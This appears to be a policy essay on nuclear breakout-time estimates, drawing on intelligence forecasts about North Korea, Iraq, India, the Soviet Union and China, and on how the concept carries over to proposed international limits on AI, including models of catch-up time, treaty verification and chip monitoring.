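| CIA, November 2002 | Uranium plant fully operational perhaps by mid-decade | A plant shown in November 2010 |

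None of these is clearly a technical error. The forecasts of 1991 and 1992 were about how soon North Korea could have a weapon, and it may have had one by 1994, as the agencies later thought likely. If it didn't, the freeze may be the reason. Albright's date assumed that construction would continue, but a political agreement stopped it. The CIA's uranium date may have been correct for a plant that nobody has found.

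Froscher borrows a distinction from the intelligence scholar Greg Treverton between puzzles, which can be solved with the right information, and mysteries, which depend on what people intend or will decide. How much plutonium a reactor can make is a puzzle, and the CIA solved it early. In April 1984, two years before the Yongbyon reactor started, it reported that the reactor could produce significant quantities of weapon-grade plutonium. North Korea's purpose for the plutonium was a mystery. Until 1989 the CIA treated a peaceful purpose as a real possibility in its papers, but by the end of 1991 the agencies were referring to a "nuclear weapons program" as a fact. Froscher finds no new technical evidence in the declassified record to explain the change.

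Even the separation plant was not proof that North Korea intended to build weapons, because the reactor's fuel corrodes in water and would have had to be processed eventually anyway. Archives opened after the Cold War suggest that North Korea had been interested in nuclear weapons since at least the 1970s, and Froscher thinks the early assessments were too cautious.

By its own account, North Korea had separated the stored plutonium by the middle of 2003, but it didn't test a nuclear device until more than three years later. Its engineers may have needed that time to build one, or its leaders may have had a finished device and chosen when to test it for political reasons. Public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, so the gap isn't a reliable measure of how long weaponization took.

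## What outcomes can and cannot confirm about breakout estimates

Analysts can fully test a breakout estimate only if a state's leaders order a dash and the state completes it. No state is known to have completed one at declared enrichment plants. The nearest case is an Iraqi programme that war cut short after five months. The remaining evidence comes from the record of intelligence forecasts and from the parts of the calculation that analysts can check separately.

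### Iraq's crash programme

In mid-August 1990, about two weeks after invading Kuwait, Iraq's leaders ordered their engineers to make a nuclear weapon from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. They wanted it within six months, according to *Iraq’s Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright 1997). Iraq was a member of the NPT and had obtained the fuel, which contained highly enriched uranium, for its French and Soviet research reactors. The engineers were to recover the uranium and enrich part of it further in a cascade of 50 centrifuges, which Iraq had not yet built.

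FAS's *Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, which draws on IAEA reports, lists the fuel Iraq held in April 1991. The unused fuel contained about 12.6 kg of U-235, half a significant quantity. The used fuel contained another 35.6 kg, but its uranium was harder to recover quickly. An analyst who counted only the U-235, nearly two significant quantities in total, could have estimated Iraq's breakout time as zero on the day of the order. The IAEA's conversion times would have suggested one to three months for the used fuel, including the time to make metal components.

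Allied bombing stopped the work in mid-January 1991, five months after the order. By then, Iraq was only ready to begin recovering the uranium. By 1996 the IAEA had found no evidence of practical progress on the cascade. Estimates of when Iraq would have finished vary widely.

| Source | What would be ready | Date | Months after the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi plan, in Albright | A weapon | February 1991 | 6 |
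| Albright's assessment | An explosive device | Summer to end of 1991, at the earliest | 10–16 |
| IAEA, in FAS | Uranium for one low-yield device | End of 1991, if all went well | 16 |
| Iraqi scientists, in FAS | An assembled device | End of 1992, at the earliest | 28 |

When American and UN officials disclosed the programme, they gave a slightly later target date than Albright does. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq’s Rush to Get Nuclear Bomb for Gulf War Disclosed* (1995), Iraq wanted a weapon by April 1991 to use against the American-led forces gathering in the Gulf. Iraq would have missed even that date by many months. Hymans goes further in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* and says that the crash programme made almost no progress.

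The delay doesn't refute an estimate of one to three months, because that is a minimum for a state with its conversion plants ready. But a prediction of when Iraq would have its material, based on that estimate, would have been wrong by a year or more. Most of the delay came from preparation, which a calculation based on the quantity of uranium leaves out.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

According to Thome (1992), a former member of the team the IAEA sent to Iraq after the war, the agency had previously known only what it learned from inspecting Iraq's declared facilities at the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. The crash programme was scheduled to take as long as the gap between inspections. The public did not learn of it until August 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had supervised Iraq's weapons programmes, defected. In late November 1990, while the crash programme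 was under way, the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Program* (1990) reported general agreement that Iraq could have a sizeable nuclear capability within a decade, but called the near term unclear.

Inspectors had also missed a much larger secret effort. Albright counts at least five enrichment methods, at a cost of more than $1 billion. The main one separated isotopes with large electromagnets, and Iraq was installing the equipment at a plant north of Baghdad and building a second, matching plant. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, some of the research took place in buildings at Tuwaitha, the complex inspectors had been visiting.

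Iraq shows that a state may put most of its effort where a breakout estimate doesn't apply, as critics of these estimates can point out. But after nearly a decade, its electromagnetic programme had produced little more than a kilogram of low-enriched uranium and virtually no highly enriched uranium. When Iraq's leaders wanted a bomb quickly, the only usable material they had was the fuel that inspectors were counting. Watching the declared stock was therefore the right way to look for a weapon within a year or two, though it gave no warning of the arsenal Iraq might have had by the mid-1990s.

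The coalition bombed Iraq because Iraq had invaded Kuwait, not because anyone had detected its crash programme to build a nuclear weapon. Someone who looked only at the outcome would count Iraq as a case where a bomb was prevented, even though detection had failed.

### How well governments have forecast nuclear programmes

Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist who worked with Adam Mount on this subject, studied American intelligence on 16 countries suspected of pursuing nuclear weapons, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s. Koch reports in *Weapons grade* that the United States overestimated capabilities in nine of the 16 cases, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. Montgomery thought many of the errors arose because existing policy had distorted the analysts' conclusions. American warnings about North Korea, for example, became more ominous as relations worsened in the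 early 2000s.

The North Korean case also shows how later evidence can change the way a claim is scored. In a working paper of June 2010, Montgomery wrote that analyses of North Korea's nuclear ability seemed "to track policy closely", and he doubted the American claim that the country was enriching uranium. Five months later, North Korea showed Hecker a hall full of centrifuges. The American claim may still have been exaggerated, but analysts could no longer safely treat it as merely a product of policy.

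Another study found less exaggeration. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* uses declassified documents to compare American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s. It concludes that the agencies did not habitually overstate the risk, except when they expected an arms race. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because Montgomery covered one government's estimates of many countries, while the later study covered three governments' estimates of two countries. The later study also included only formal assessments sent to senior officials.

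Few of these assessments are breakout estimates, but one British series comes close. In July 1965 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepares assessments for the British government, wrote that India could test a first device 12 to 18 months after deciding to. In October the committee gave the same period for a different endpoint, "a nuclear weapon".

India's scientists formally restarted work on nuclear devices in 1972 and exploded one in May 1974. The work took about 17 to 28 months, depending on the month it began. That is somewhat longer than the British figure, even though India had had several more years to develop its nuclear industry. The comparison is rough because India had authorised theoretical work earlier, and analysts could reasonably count from then. The British figure was much too short for a deliverable weapon, since India probably could not deliver one until about 1990.

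The committee also tried to forecast India's decision, predicting in 1969 that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. The test came five years and four months later, so the forecast was literally correct but would have been wrong with a six-year horizon. A score based on such forecasts mostly measures how well analysts judged a government's intentions, and is weak evidence of whether they correctly estimated how long the work would take.

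### States that finished early

An estimate of the minimum time a state needs is proved wrong only if a state finishes sooner. At least twice, a country has been ready earlier than an American estimate predicted, though neither was a breakout estimate in the modern sense.

According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, American intelligence agencies thought at the end of the Second World War that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in 1953. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, expected the Soviets to take 20 years. The Soviet Union tested its first device in August 1949.

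The Chinese case is closer to a breakout estimate because the CIA's error was about fissile material. In 1964 the agency identified a nuclear test site in western China that would be ready in about two months, but it estimated that China would not have enough material for a device until the middle of 1965. The Jewish Policy Center's *America's Nuclear Nightmares* says the agency expected China to use plutonium from a small reactor. China tested a device that October using enriched uranium instead.

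The CIA may have been right about how fast the reactor could make plutonium, but it had calculated the time for the wrong route. A well-calculated estimate of breakout time at declared plants can fail in the same way if the state has a plant that analysts don't know about.

### How long weapons projects have taken

Hymans counts 17 projects since the beginning of the nuclear age in which a country's top leaders had clearly committed to building the bomb. The seven earliest all succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Only three of the ten later ones had succeeded by the time he wrote, and those took about 17 years on average. He counts a project as successful when it produces a first big explosion or, in countries that didn't test, working weapons.

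Later projects were not faster, even though much of the science became public during this period. Hymans blames management, arguing that political leaders in many of the later states interfered with technical work and rewarded loyalty over competence, whereas the earlier projects mostly left scientists to run their own work. China was a partial exception, because a general protected its scientists from politics long enough for them to finish three years ahead of schedule.

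These averages aren't directly comparable with breakout times. Most of the 17 projects had to create an industry from nothing, while a breakout estimate starts from plants and uranium the state already has. The averages also cover only the projects that succeeded, and some of the others ended for reasons that had little to do with competence. But Hymans's evidence shows that access to the technology is a poor guide to speed, which is a reason to expect real attempts to take longer than the calculated minimum.

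### Whether latent capability predicts a bomb

Researchers could also test whether states with greater nuclear capability more often go on to seek or acquire weapons. They have already assembled some of the data needed. In *Almost Nuclear*, Fuhrmann, Tkach and Martinec define latency as the capacity to produce nuclear weapons quickly in a crisis, and ask how common it is and why countries develop it.

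Brewer's *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* summarises the best-known results, from Fuhrmann and Tkach and from Mehta and Whitlark. These results concern how other governments treat a latent state. Evidence that latency deters or provokes attackers wouldn't show whether the state will build a bomb, or whether it would need two months or six to make the material.

Simple counts suggest that states with the capability and interest to build nuclear weapons often don't end up with them. Of the thirty or so states that explored nuclear weapons, Levite and Dalton name seven that crossed the threshold or tried to. India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea succeeded, Israel is assumed to have done so, and outsiders stopped Iraq and Iran. About one in six of the states that explored weapons therefore acquired them. Among the later projects Hymans counted, three in ten succeeded, but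 he included only states that had firmly committed to getting weapons.

A proper statistical study would follow every capable country year by year and compare its breakout time with what it did next. The study would include very few cases of a country building a bomb, too few to separate the effect of a one-month breakout time from that of a six-month one. Cause and effect would also be hard to establish. Governments that want a weapons option build enrichment plants, so short breakout times might precede bombs even if the plants had no influence on the decision to build a bomb.

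### Which links have been tested

Some links in the estimate have much better evidence than others. In the table, "failure" means a result that would show the usual assumption to be wrong or unsafe.

| Link | Evidence for it | Tests so far | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity of material | The IAEA's significant quantity, agreed by governments | Fails as a strict minimum, since experienced states use less | A first weapon made with much less than 25 kg of U-235 |
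| Enrichment work | Conservation of mass and the value function | Constantly, in commercial enrichment | A plant that does the job with less work than the formula requires |
| Plant performance | Inspectors' production records | Well for Iran's IR-1, poorly for newer machines and for rearranged cascades | Material ready before the estimated minimum |
| Weaponization | Past programmes, expert judgment | A few loose comparisons, such as India in 1972–74 | A device ready before the shortest estimate |
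| Detection and response | Inspection schedules, past crises | Several times, with serious failures in Iraq and North Korea | Material ready before others notice or can act |
| Political decision | Intelligence on leaders, past behaviour | Often, with mixed results | An order to build while agencies say none is likely |

The formula for enrichment work is as well established as anything in the subject. Analysts can regularly check their estimates of plant performance by predicting how much uranium a plant will produce in the next three months and comparing the prediction with the measurements in inspectors' reports. Iran's production from 2007 to 2021 allowed many such comparisons for its oldest centrifuge model. But nobody has observed an Iranian plant switching to weapon-grade production, so the time for that step is still an assumption.

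Governments can also detect a programme and still have no usable response. The CIA's *Improving Role of Intel* says that policymakers concluded, rightly or wrongly, that they had no strong means of blocking the North Korean, Israeli, Indian or Pakistani weapons programmes once these were fully under way.

### The case for trusting the estimate

Supporters of breakout time can make their case even if no state has ever attempted a breakout. A state can't build a nuclear weapon without fissile material. Producing that material follows known physics, and inspectors can measure most of the inputs. If a plant can do 5,000 SWU a year and the material requires 5,000 SWU, the state can't have it next month. A government can rely on that conclusion because it doesn't depend on what the state's leaders want.

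This is a strong argument, but only for an estimate of the earliest date by which known plants could produce the material from known stocks. It works best when the estimated time is long. If the estimate is a year, an error of two months leaves most of the warning time intact, but if it is a week, the physics alone cannot establish whether there would be enough warning.

A breakout estimate doesn't measure how likely a state is to attempt breakout. The Arms Control Association observes that every country has a breakout timeline. It would be years for most countries and short for a few with large civil nuclear industries, yet hardly anyone worries about the Netherlands or Japan as they do about Iran. People who treat a short breakout time as a sign of danger are adding a judgment about the government, often without saying so.

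### Breakout time and the chance of a weapon

The chance that a state will have a new weapon within a year can be written as

P(weapon) = P(decision) × P(success | decision)

where P(decision) is the chance that its leaders order a weapon at the start of the year, and P(success | decision) is the chance that they then have one by the end of it. For simplicity, this ignores orders given later in the year. Breakout time affects the second factor directly. It affects the first only if leaders take it into account.

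In the earlier example, a state needs five months to make the other components and one more month for the work that has to wait for the uranium. If its breakout time is twelve months, the weapon takes thirteen months, so the state is very unlikely to finish within a year. If its breakout time is either five months or a week, the weapon takes six months. The percentages below are illustrative and do not describe any real country.

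| Breakout time | Chance of a decision | Chance of success after a decision | Chance of a weapon within the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 5 months | 2% | 40% | 0.8% |
| 1 week | 2% | 50% | 1.0% |
| 1 week | 10% | 50% | 5.0% |

When breakout time falls from five months to one week, the chance of a weapon rises only from 0.8 to 1.0 percent. It rises because other governments would have less time to notice the enrichment and stop it. If the chance of a decision to build a weapon rises from 2 to 10 percent, with the same plants and uranium, the chance of a weapon becomes five times as high.

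The result depends on how often other governments would stop a dash. If they would almost always stop one that took five months, the chance of success in that row might be 5 percent instead of 40. The total would then rise tenfold, from 0.1 to 1.0 percent, when breakout time fell to a week. But it could not exceed 2 percent, which is the chance that the state's leaders order a weapon at all.

A shorter breakout time may also change the decision. Leaders who know they could finish quickly may feel less need to start now, or they may be tempted by the chance to finish before anyone reacts. In the example, if the fall to one week lowered the chance of a decision from 2 percent to 1.6 percent, the total would be 0.8 percent, the same as with a breakout time of five months. If it raised the chance of a decision, both effects would increase the total. The available studies of latency don't establish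 which response is more common.

Defenders of the indicator can reasonably reply that a nuclear weapon could do so much harm that even a fraction of a percentage point of added risk may justify expensive precautions. They can also reply that intentions can change much faster than nuclear facilities. Iraq's leaders ordered their crash programme within weeks of invading Kuwait, and a government that had planned its defences around their earlier intentions would have had little time to adjust. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* gives this second reply some support, since it finds that more information about intentions did not in itself make assessments more accurate.

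The same study also finds that a country's attitude to treaties and inspections gives essential clues to its intentions, so analysts can look beyond centrifuge counts. Levite and Dalton go further and consider a state's motives and intent more relevant than the time it needs for a significant quantity, which they regard as at best a partial and imprecise indication of what might lead it to build a weapon. A breakout estimate doesn't show how likely a state is to decide to build a weapon, which a government needs to know if it must decide this month whether an attack on its neighbour is justified.

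### Routes the estimate does not cover

The calculation leaves out secret production, but defenders of the estimate can reply that limits on declared uranium slow secret production too. Iraq's experience partly supports this. Without low-enriched uranium to start from, its electromagnetic plant was unlikely to produce a first 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium before mid-1993. Albright thinks it might have done so as early as 1992 with a suitable stock. Iraq had tried and failed to get such a stock abroad, outside safeguards.

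### Warnings that change the outcome

Acting on a warning can remove the evidence that would have tested it. In June 1981, for example, Israel destroyed Iraq's French-supplied Osirak reactor shortly before it was due to start. Iraqi scientists had calculated that it could make at most 2 kg of plutonium a year. Albright reports unofficial French estimates of about twice that amount and Israeli estimates of about four times that amount. Measured against the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg, the reactor would have needed about four years, two years or one year to make enough for a weapon. The difference mattered greatly to the decision to attack, but nobody can now measure which estimate was right because Israel destroyed the reactor before it ran.

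The attack also changed what Iraq did next. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the head of its enrichment programme, told inspectors that the programme could not have gone ahead without the bombing. He had an interest in presenting his work as a reaction to an attack, but Hymans also says that the bombing originally prompted the secret project. If Jaffar and Hymans are right, a warning about a reactor that inspectors could visit helped to create a programme that they knew nothing about.

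Looking only at cases where nobody intervened doesn't solve the problem, because governments tend to leave a programme alone when they think they can't stop it or don't much mind it. The four countries where policymakers saw no strong means of intervening all acquired weapons, or are assumed to have done so. That doesn't show that intervention would have succeeded there, or that Iraq would have had a bomb without it. Similarly, a bank that refuses every applicant with a low credit score never learns how many would have repaid.

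Defenders answer that warnings are meant to prevent the event, so it would be perverse to demand that some go unheeded to improve the record. They can also test predictions about what happens before anyone responds, such as how fast a stockpile will grow. Such tests are a reasonable check on estimates of nuclear material, but they don't show whether a state was about to build a bomb, which is usually the claim that matters when a government proposes to use force.

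Some responses do test that claim, because they let outsiders see what was there. The American visit to Kumchang-ri in North Korea corrected a mistake after some months of negotiation. The United States corrected its mistake about Iraq only after invading in 2003, when it was free to search the country for the weapons programmes it had gone to war over and did not find them. Koch recounts that President George W. Bush later called his decision to go to war on faulty intelligence the biggest regret of his presidency.

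## Breakout time in proposed agreements to limit AI

No international agreement yet caps how capable AI systems may become, so there are no past violations to show how quickly a country could break one. Any estimate would have to come from an understanding of how developers make progress, much as the estimates for Iran came from the physics of enrichment. Since 2025, several writers have applied the term "breakout time", or the reasoning behind it, to AI agreements. They consider the time a violator would need to build a dangerous AI system or a prerequisite, such as advanced chips or a data centre.

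### A limit set in years

An online proposal from September 2026 borrows the idea of breakout time most directly. It was published ahead of a summit between Donald Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, and is modelled on the 2015 Iran deal. It would limit AI so that a skilled team with ample resources, starting from the permitted models, would need at least two to three years to reach dangerous capability. It defines that as AI that can improve itself without human help, or AI that can enable biological weapons attacks on people. Most plans for a pause would instead freeze companies at their present level, ban systems above some level of capability, or cap the number of chips anyone may use.

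The limit is set this way mainly because AI speeds up its own development. Models that help researchers write code and test ideas shorten the work of building the next model. The author therefore expects the step from 80 to 100 percent of the way to danger to take less time than the step from 60 to 80 percent. A model could itself be harmless and still leave a violator so close to building a dangerous one that nobody would catch the violation in time.

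The author contrasts this with uranium, where having half the material for a bomb does nothing to speed up production of the other half. The contrast is less sharp, because a state that has enriched uranium to 60 percent has done 98 percent of the enrichment work. But enrichment still differs from AI research in two ways: a centrifuge works no faster at the end of the job than at the beginning, and analysts can calculate how much work remains.

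The target of two to three years allows for error. The author wants to be confident that the true figure is at least one year, because many institutions hold their top-level meetings only annually, but admits that this minimum is somewhat arbitrary. It would be tolerable if an estimate of three years turned out to be one year, but not if an estimate of one year turned out to be four months. In both examples, the estimate is three times too long, a larger error than most of the disputes over Iran's centrifuges involved.

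Negotiators could reach the target breakout time with different combinations of model and chip limits. The author suggests that allowing OpenAI's GPT-6 with some maximum number of chips might give about the same breakout time as allowing only a weaker model, Anthropic's Fable 5.0, with twice as many chips. The limits would also change over time. If someone leaked a method that made training 20 percent more efficient, the authority overseeing the pause might order the most capable permitted model destroyed and make the previous model the new limit. If someone released a model above the limit for anyone to download, the authority would cut the number of chips that each organisation could hold.

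Some existing models might have to be destroyed. The author believes that at the current pace, AI is only one to two years from improving itself without help, which is already less than the target. The author's "gut instinct" is to destroy the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. This would lengthen AI's breakout time, as removing enriched uranium lengthened Iran's. But the author offers no method for calculating the breakout time for a given model and number of chips.

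### How a follower catches up

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a mathematical model to calculate breakout times, though from assumed inputs. The model measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate the engineering of machine learning systems, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the leading country goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months at full speed.

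Research at the top of this scale goes ten times as fast as at the bottom with the same compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use). The leader takes about 15 months to get halfway and only three more to finish. A pause at the halfway point would therefore leave a violator three months from the end, rather than the nine that steady progress would leave. By Gan's formula, a limit would have to be set only about a tenth of the way up the scale to leave twelve months on this path. This supports the September proposal's reason for measuring a limit by time, but it also suggests that a limit of two to three years might have to be set even lower.

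A second country, the follower, is six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader:

follower's speed = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader halts, diffusion slows as the gap narrows, because less remains to be learned. In a simplified version where the follower's own research keeps a steady speed, the time it needs to draw level is

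catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

where u is the speed of diffusion divided by the speed of own research at the moment the leader halts.

Gan takes the six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculates the value of u they imply. In the simplified version, u is about 3.9, which means diffusion supplies 80 percent of the follower's initial progress. The follower then closes about 69 percent of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. In the full model, where research accelerates, diffusion's initial share is 81 percent, though nobody has measured this share directly.

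A six-month lead therefore gives a halted leader twelve months before the follower overtakes it, but only if the follower learns mostly from the leader. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up within six months.

### The shrinking response window

Now suppose both countries agree to pause, and the follower secretly resumes. The leader can answer by restarting its own programme, if it finds out in time. Gan calls the time available the response window:

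response window = catch-up time − time needed to restart

As with a nuclear dash, inspectors must detect the breakout early enough to leave time for a response before it is complete.

The window shrinks even if both countries comply. They stop improving their models, but Gan assumes that they keep adding chips and that compute doubles every six months. A follower that cheats later therefore starts with the same models and more chips. A similar Iran deal would have let Iran install more centrifuges every month as long as it didn't run them.

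The catch-up time starts at 12 months and falls to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two, so an inspection standard that was good enough at the start can fail later. If the follower starts cheating in month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met a standard that requires detection within a year, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found out.

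Gan then asks when an agreement would still be worth keeping. He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it breaks out and the other doesn't respond in time. If a country is caught breaking out, both race and its payoff is 1.0. With a probability p of being caught, the average payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2p, which no longer exceeds the payoff from complying once p reaches 32 percent. If inspectors would detect an existing breakout at an average rate of m times a month, their chance of detecting it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). That chance reaches 32 percent when m × w is 0.383.

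Monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. That caps m at 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556 findings a month. The shortest window in which affordable monitoring can still deter a breakout is therefore

0.383 / 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months

The table assumes that the leader can restart at once.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Affordable? |
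|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, deterrence is still technically possible, but the countries would lose more from it than they would gain from cooperation.

### What the dates depend on

Gan calls the calibration illustrative and says the closing dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. Several inputs are judgments from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and he had no evidence to guide the values he assigns to survival and control. Varying one input at a time changes the closing date substantially.

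| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries also verify equal safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never |

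The example assumes a 36-month pause. By month 31.8, the scheduled restart would come before a breakout could succeed, so the game no longer applies and cooperation does not fail at that point.

Gan intends the model to test plans such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. Most of the closing dates in his examples fall within roughly the first two years of a pause, but Plan A's pause lasts five years. For the agreement to last that long, cheaper monitoring or verified safety research would have to extend it much further than in his main example.

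An agreement can also be "supportable" even if a breakout would probably succeed. A 32 percent chance of detection deters a government with these payoffs, but one that tried anyway would have a 68 percent chance of success. Inspectors would need a rate of 0.19 findings a month to have a 90 percent chance of catching a breakout within the first twelve months, about three and a half times the rate either country would pay for. A government that considers a breakout catastrophic may not accept an agreement that relies on its rival making the same calculation as Gan.

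The model also assumes that what matters is whether the leader is overtaken. In Gan's calibration, a follower that breaks out at the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the top of the scale first, at month 39.6. If the goal is to reach the top first, that breakout fails even though no one responded to it.

The finding that the window shrinks is more robust than the dates, because it follows from the growth in compute. Gan assumes this growth, but an agreement could restrict it. In his model, a follower with fixed compute would need more than twelve months to catch up, and that time would not shrink as the pause went on. This is a strong argument for limiting the number of chips as well as the training of new models, as the September proposal would.

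### Secret chips and data centres

A violator that doesn't already have enough chips must make or obtain them and put them in a building before it can train anything. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, treat each step as having its own breakout time. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. Their research agenda lists about 400 questions, and those on breakout time include:

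- How long would China or North Korea need to make a chip comparable to Nvidia's H100, given the state of its chip industry?
- How long would a state need to build a secret AI data centre?
- How much would older chip factories reduce performance? By a factor of 1.3, or by a factor of five?
- How far could a violator expand chip production if it made this a very high priority?
- How could an agreement lengthen the breakout time for dangerous AI, for example by dismantling the chip supply chain, and how long does that time need to be?

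Negotiators with Iran answered the last question with "a year", but Barnett and Scher leave it open. The other questions resemble those about a secret enrichment plant. A state with an undeclared stock of chips could skip chip production, just as a state with an undeclared stock of 60 percent uranium could skip most of the enrichment.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses some evidence on data-centre construction times to set the notice a country should give before leaving an agreement that caps the computing used in training. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build the facilities. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but developers completed the fastest frontier build so far in about four. Finke therefore recommends four months' notice,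 so that members could leave in time to stay ahead of such a country.

Finke does not call this a breakout time, but his reasoning is similar. He uses the shortest observed case, as analysts of Iran do when they want a realistic minimum. The calculation leaves little room for late detection. If members notice the construction after two months and then give four months' notice, they cannot act until two months after the new data centre is ready. They would still have some protection, because they already have working data centres and the newcomer has to train its model. Finke also warns that construction could become faster, especially if the cap applies to smaller facilities.

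### Chips can be counted, but how much is dangerous?

Chips are the nearest counterpart to centrifuges. Barnett and Scher give four reasons for monitoring them: large numbers of chips are detectable, advanced training needs many of them, they are easy to count, and a few companies control the supply chain. In one respect, chips are easier to monitor than centrifuges. The September proposal notes that several countries can supply most centrifuge parts, whereas a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. ASML makes about 60 of these machines a year, at $200 million to $400 million each.

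An analyst could even write a formula like the one for enrichment:

training time = operations needed / (number of chips × operations per chip per day)

The operations are floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that a chip performs. The number of chips and their speed correspond to the number of centrifuges and their output in SWU. The operations needed would correspond to the enrichment work for one significant quantity, but this part of the comparison does not hold.

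Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. Because of this uncertainty, their draft treaty, also from MIRI, sets a low limit. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which were already public, took about four and five times as much computing to train as the ban would allow.

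The amount of computing needed to reach a given capability also falls as algorithms and data improve. Scher and colleagues say that the capability of models trained at a given scale rises rapidly. By contrast, the minimum enrichment work needed to make a given uranium product is the same today as in 1941.

The table shows how much both problems matter for a hidden stock of 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. All the figures are illustrative assumptions.

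| FLOP needed for a dangerous model today | Training time today | In two years, if the need halves every year | In two years, if it halves every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 29 days | 7 days | 2 days |
| 10^26 | 9.5 months | 10 weeks | 18 days |
| 10^27 | 8 years | 2 years | 6 months |

Inspectors could know the exact number of chips and still not know whether the breakout time was a month or eight years. The hundredfold range in this table is far wider than the disagreement over the IAEA's significant quantity, which critics wanted to cut to an eighth. Breakout time also depends on more than the amount of initial training, because developers can improve a finished model by training it further or by giving it more computing power when it answers.

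An agreement might slow the improvement in algorithms. Scher and colleagues would restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every mental task. Barnett and Scher add that such research might become harder for violators, who would lack resources and access to private work. But they ask whether blocking access to chips would slow research, since experiments require chips, or push researchers to find more efficient methods. Inspectors would have more trouble finding a small group working on algorithms than a hall full of centrifuges.

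### The starting point

A breakout estimate also needs a starting point. For Iran, this was the declared stock of uranium. For AI, it is the best model a violator can get, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. As the September proposal acknowledges, destroying the most advanced models cannot push the starting point back past the best open-weight model.

The proposal estimates that the best open-weight models are six to eight months behind the leading closed ones. Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese developers are similar, though they compare different groups of models. Scher and colleagues estimated about six months in 2025, and Finke estimated about seven in 2026. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's range of four to eight months for a follower's lag.

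These lags allow a rough check of the September target. If self-improving AI is one to two years from the frontier, as the proposal's author believes, it is about 1.5 to 2.7 years from the best open-weight models at the same pace. Destroying every closed model would therefore barely achieve a breakout time of two to three years, if at all. Limits on chips would have to provide the remaining time, and they might, because the industry's current pace depends on far more chips than a violator could easily hide.

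A lag in months, however, describes a follower that is still learning from an advancing leader, so it is not itself a breakout time. Once the leader halts, a follower with the same lag could take twelve months to catch up or fewer than six, depending on how much it had been learning from the leader. If someone steals a frontier model's weights, the lag disappears at once. Barnett and Scher judged in 2025 that AI companies fell far short of the security needed to keep out a determined state.

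### Objections to the nuclear analogy

In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz argue that AI lacks the features that made nuclear controls workable. One is an input that governments can withhold, such as plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to get. Chips are only a partial equivalent for AI, because smugglers have reportedly taken advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale, Chinese companies may eventually make their own, and better algorithms reduce the need for them.

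The argument overstates the contrast, because enriched uranium is scarce only until a state builds the plants to make it, as Pakistan and North Korea did. In *AI and the A-bomb*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) also reject the nuclear model, but they concede that chips resemble enrichment as a finite physical input and that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply. Supporters of chip controls accept that the controls may not work forever. Barnett and Scher say the current advantage could end if countries build their own chip industries or if dangerous training comes to need far fewer chips. Smuggling is a more immediate problem for a breakout estimate, because it creates a hidden stock of chips that analysts can't count.

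Both articles object that AI is useful for too many things. Klyman and Piliero write that nuclear programmes have a hard line between peaceful and military use, while the same AI system that helps chemists find drugs could help a terrorist make nerve agents. Iran's enrichment plants also lacked such a line, and the 2015 deal limited their capacity instead of banning them. A limit on AI development could similarly leave people free to use existing models. But it would cost far more, because few economies depend on enriching uranium, whereas Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up beneficial AI capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

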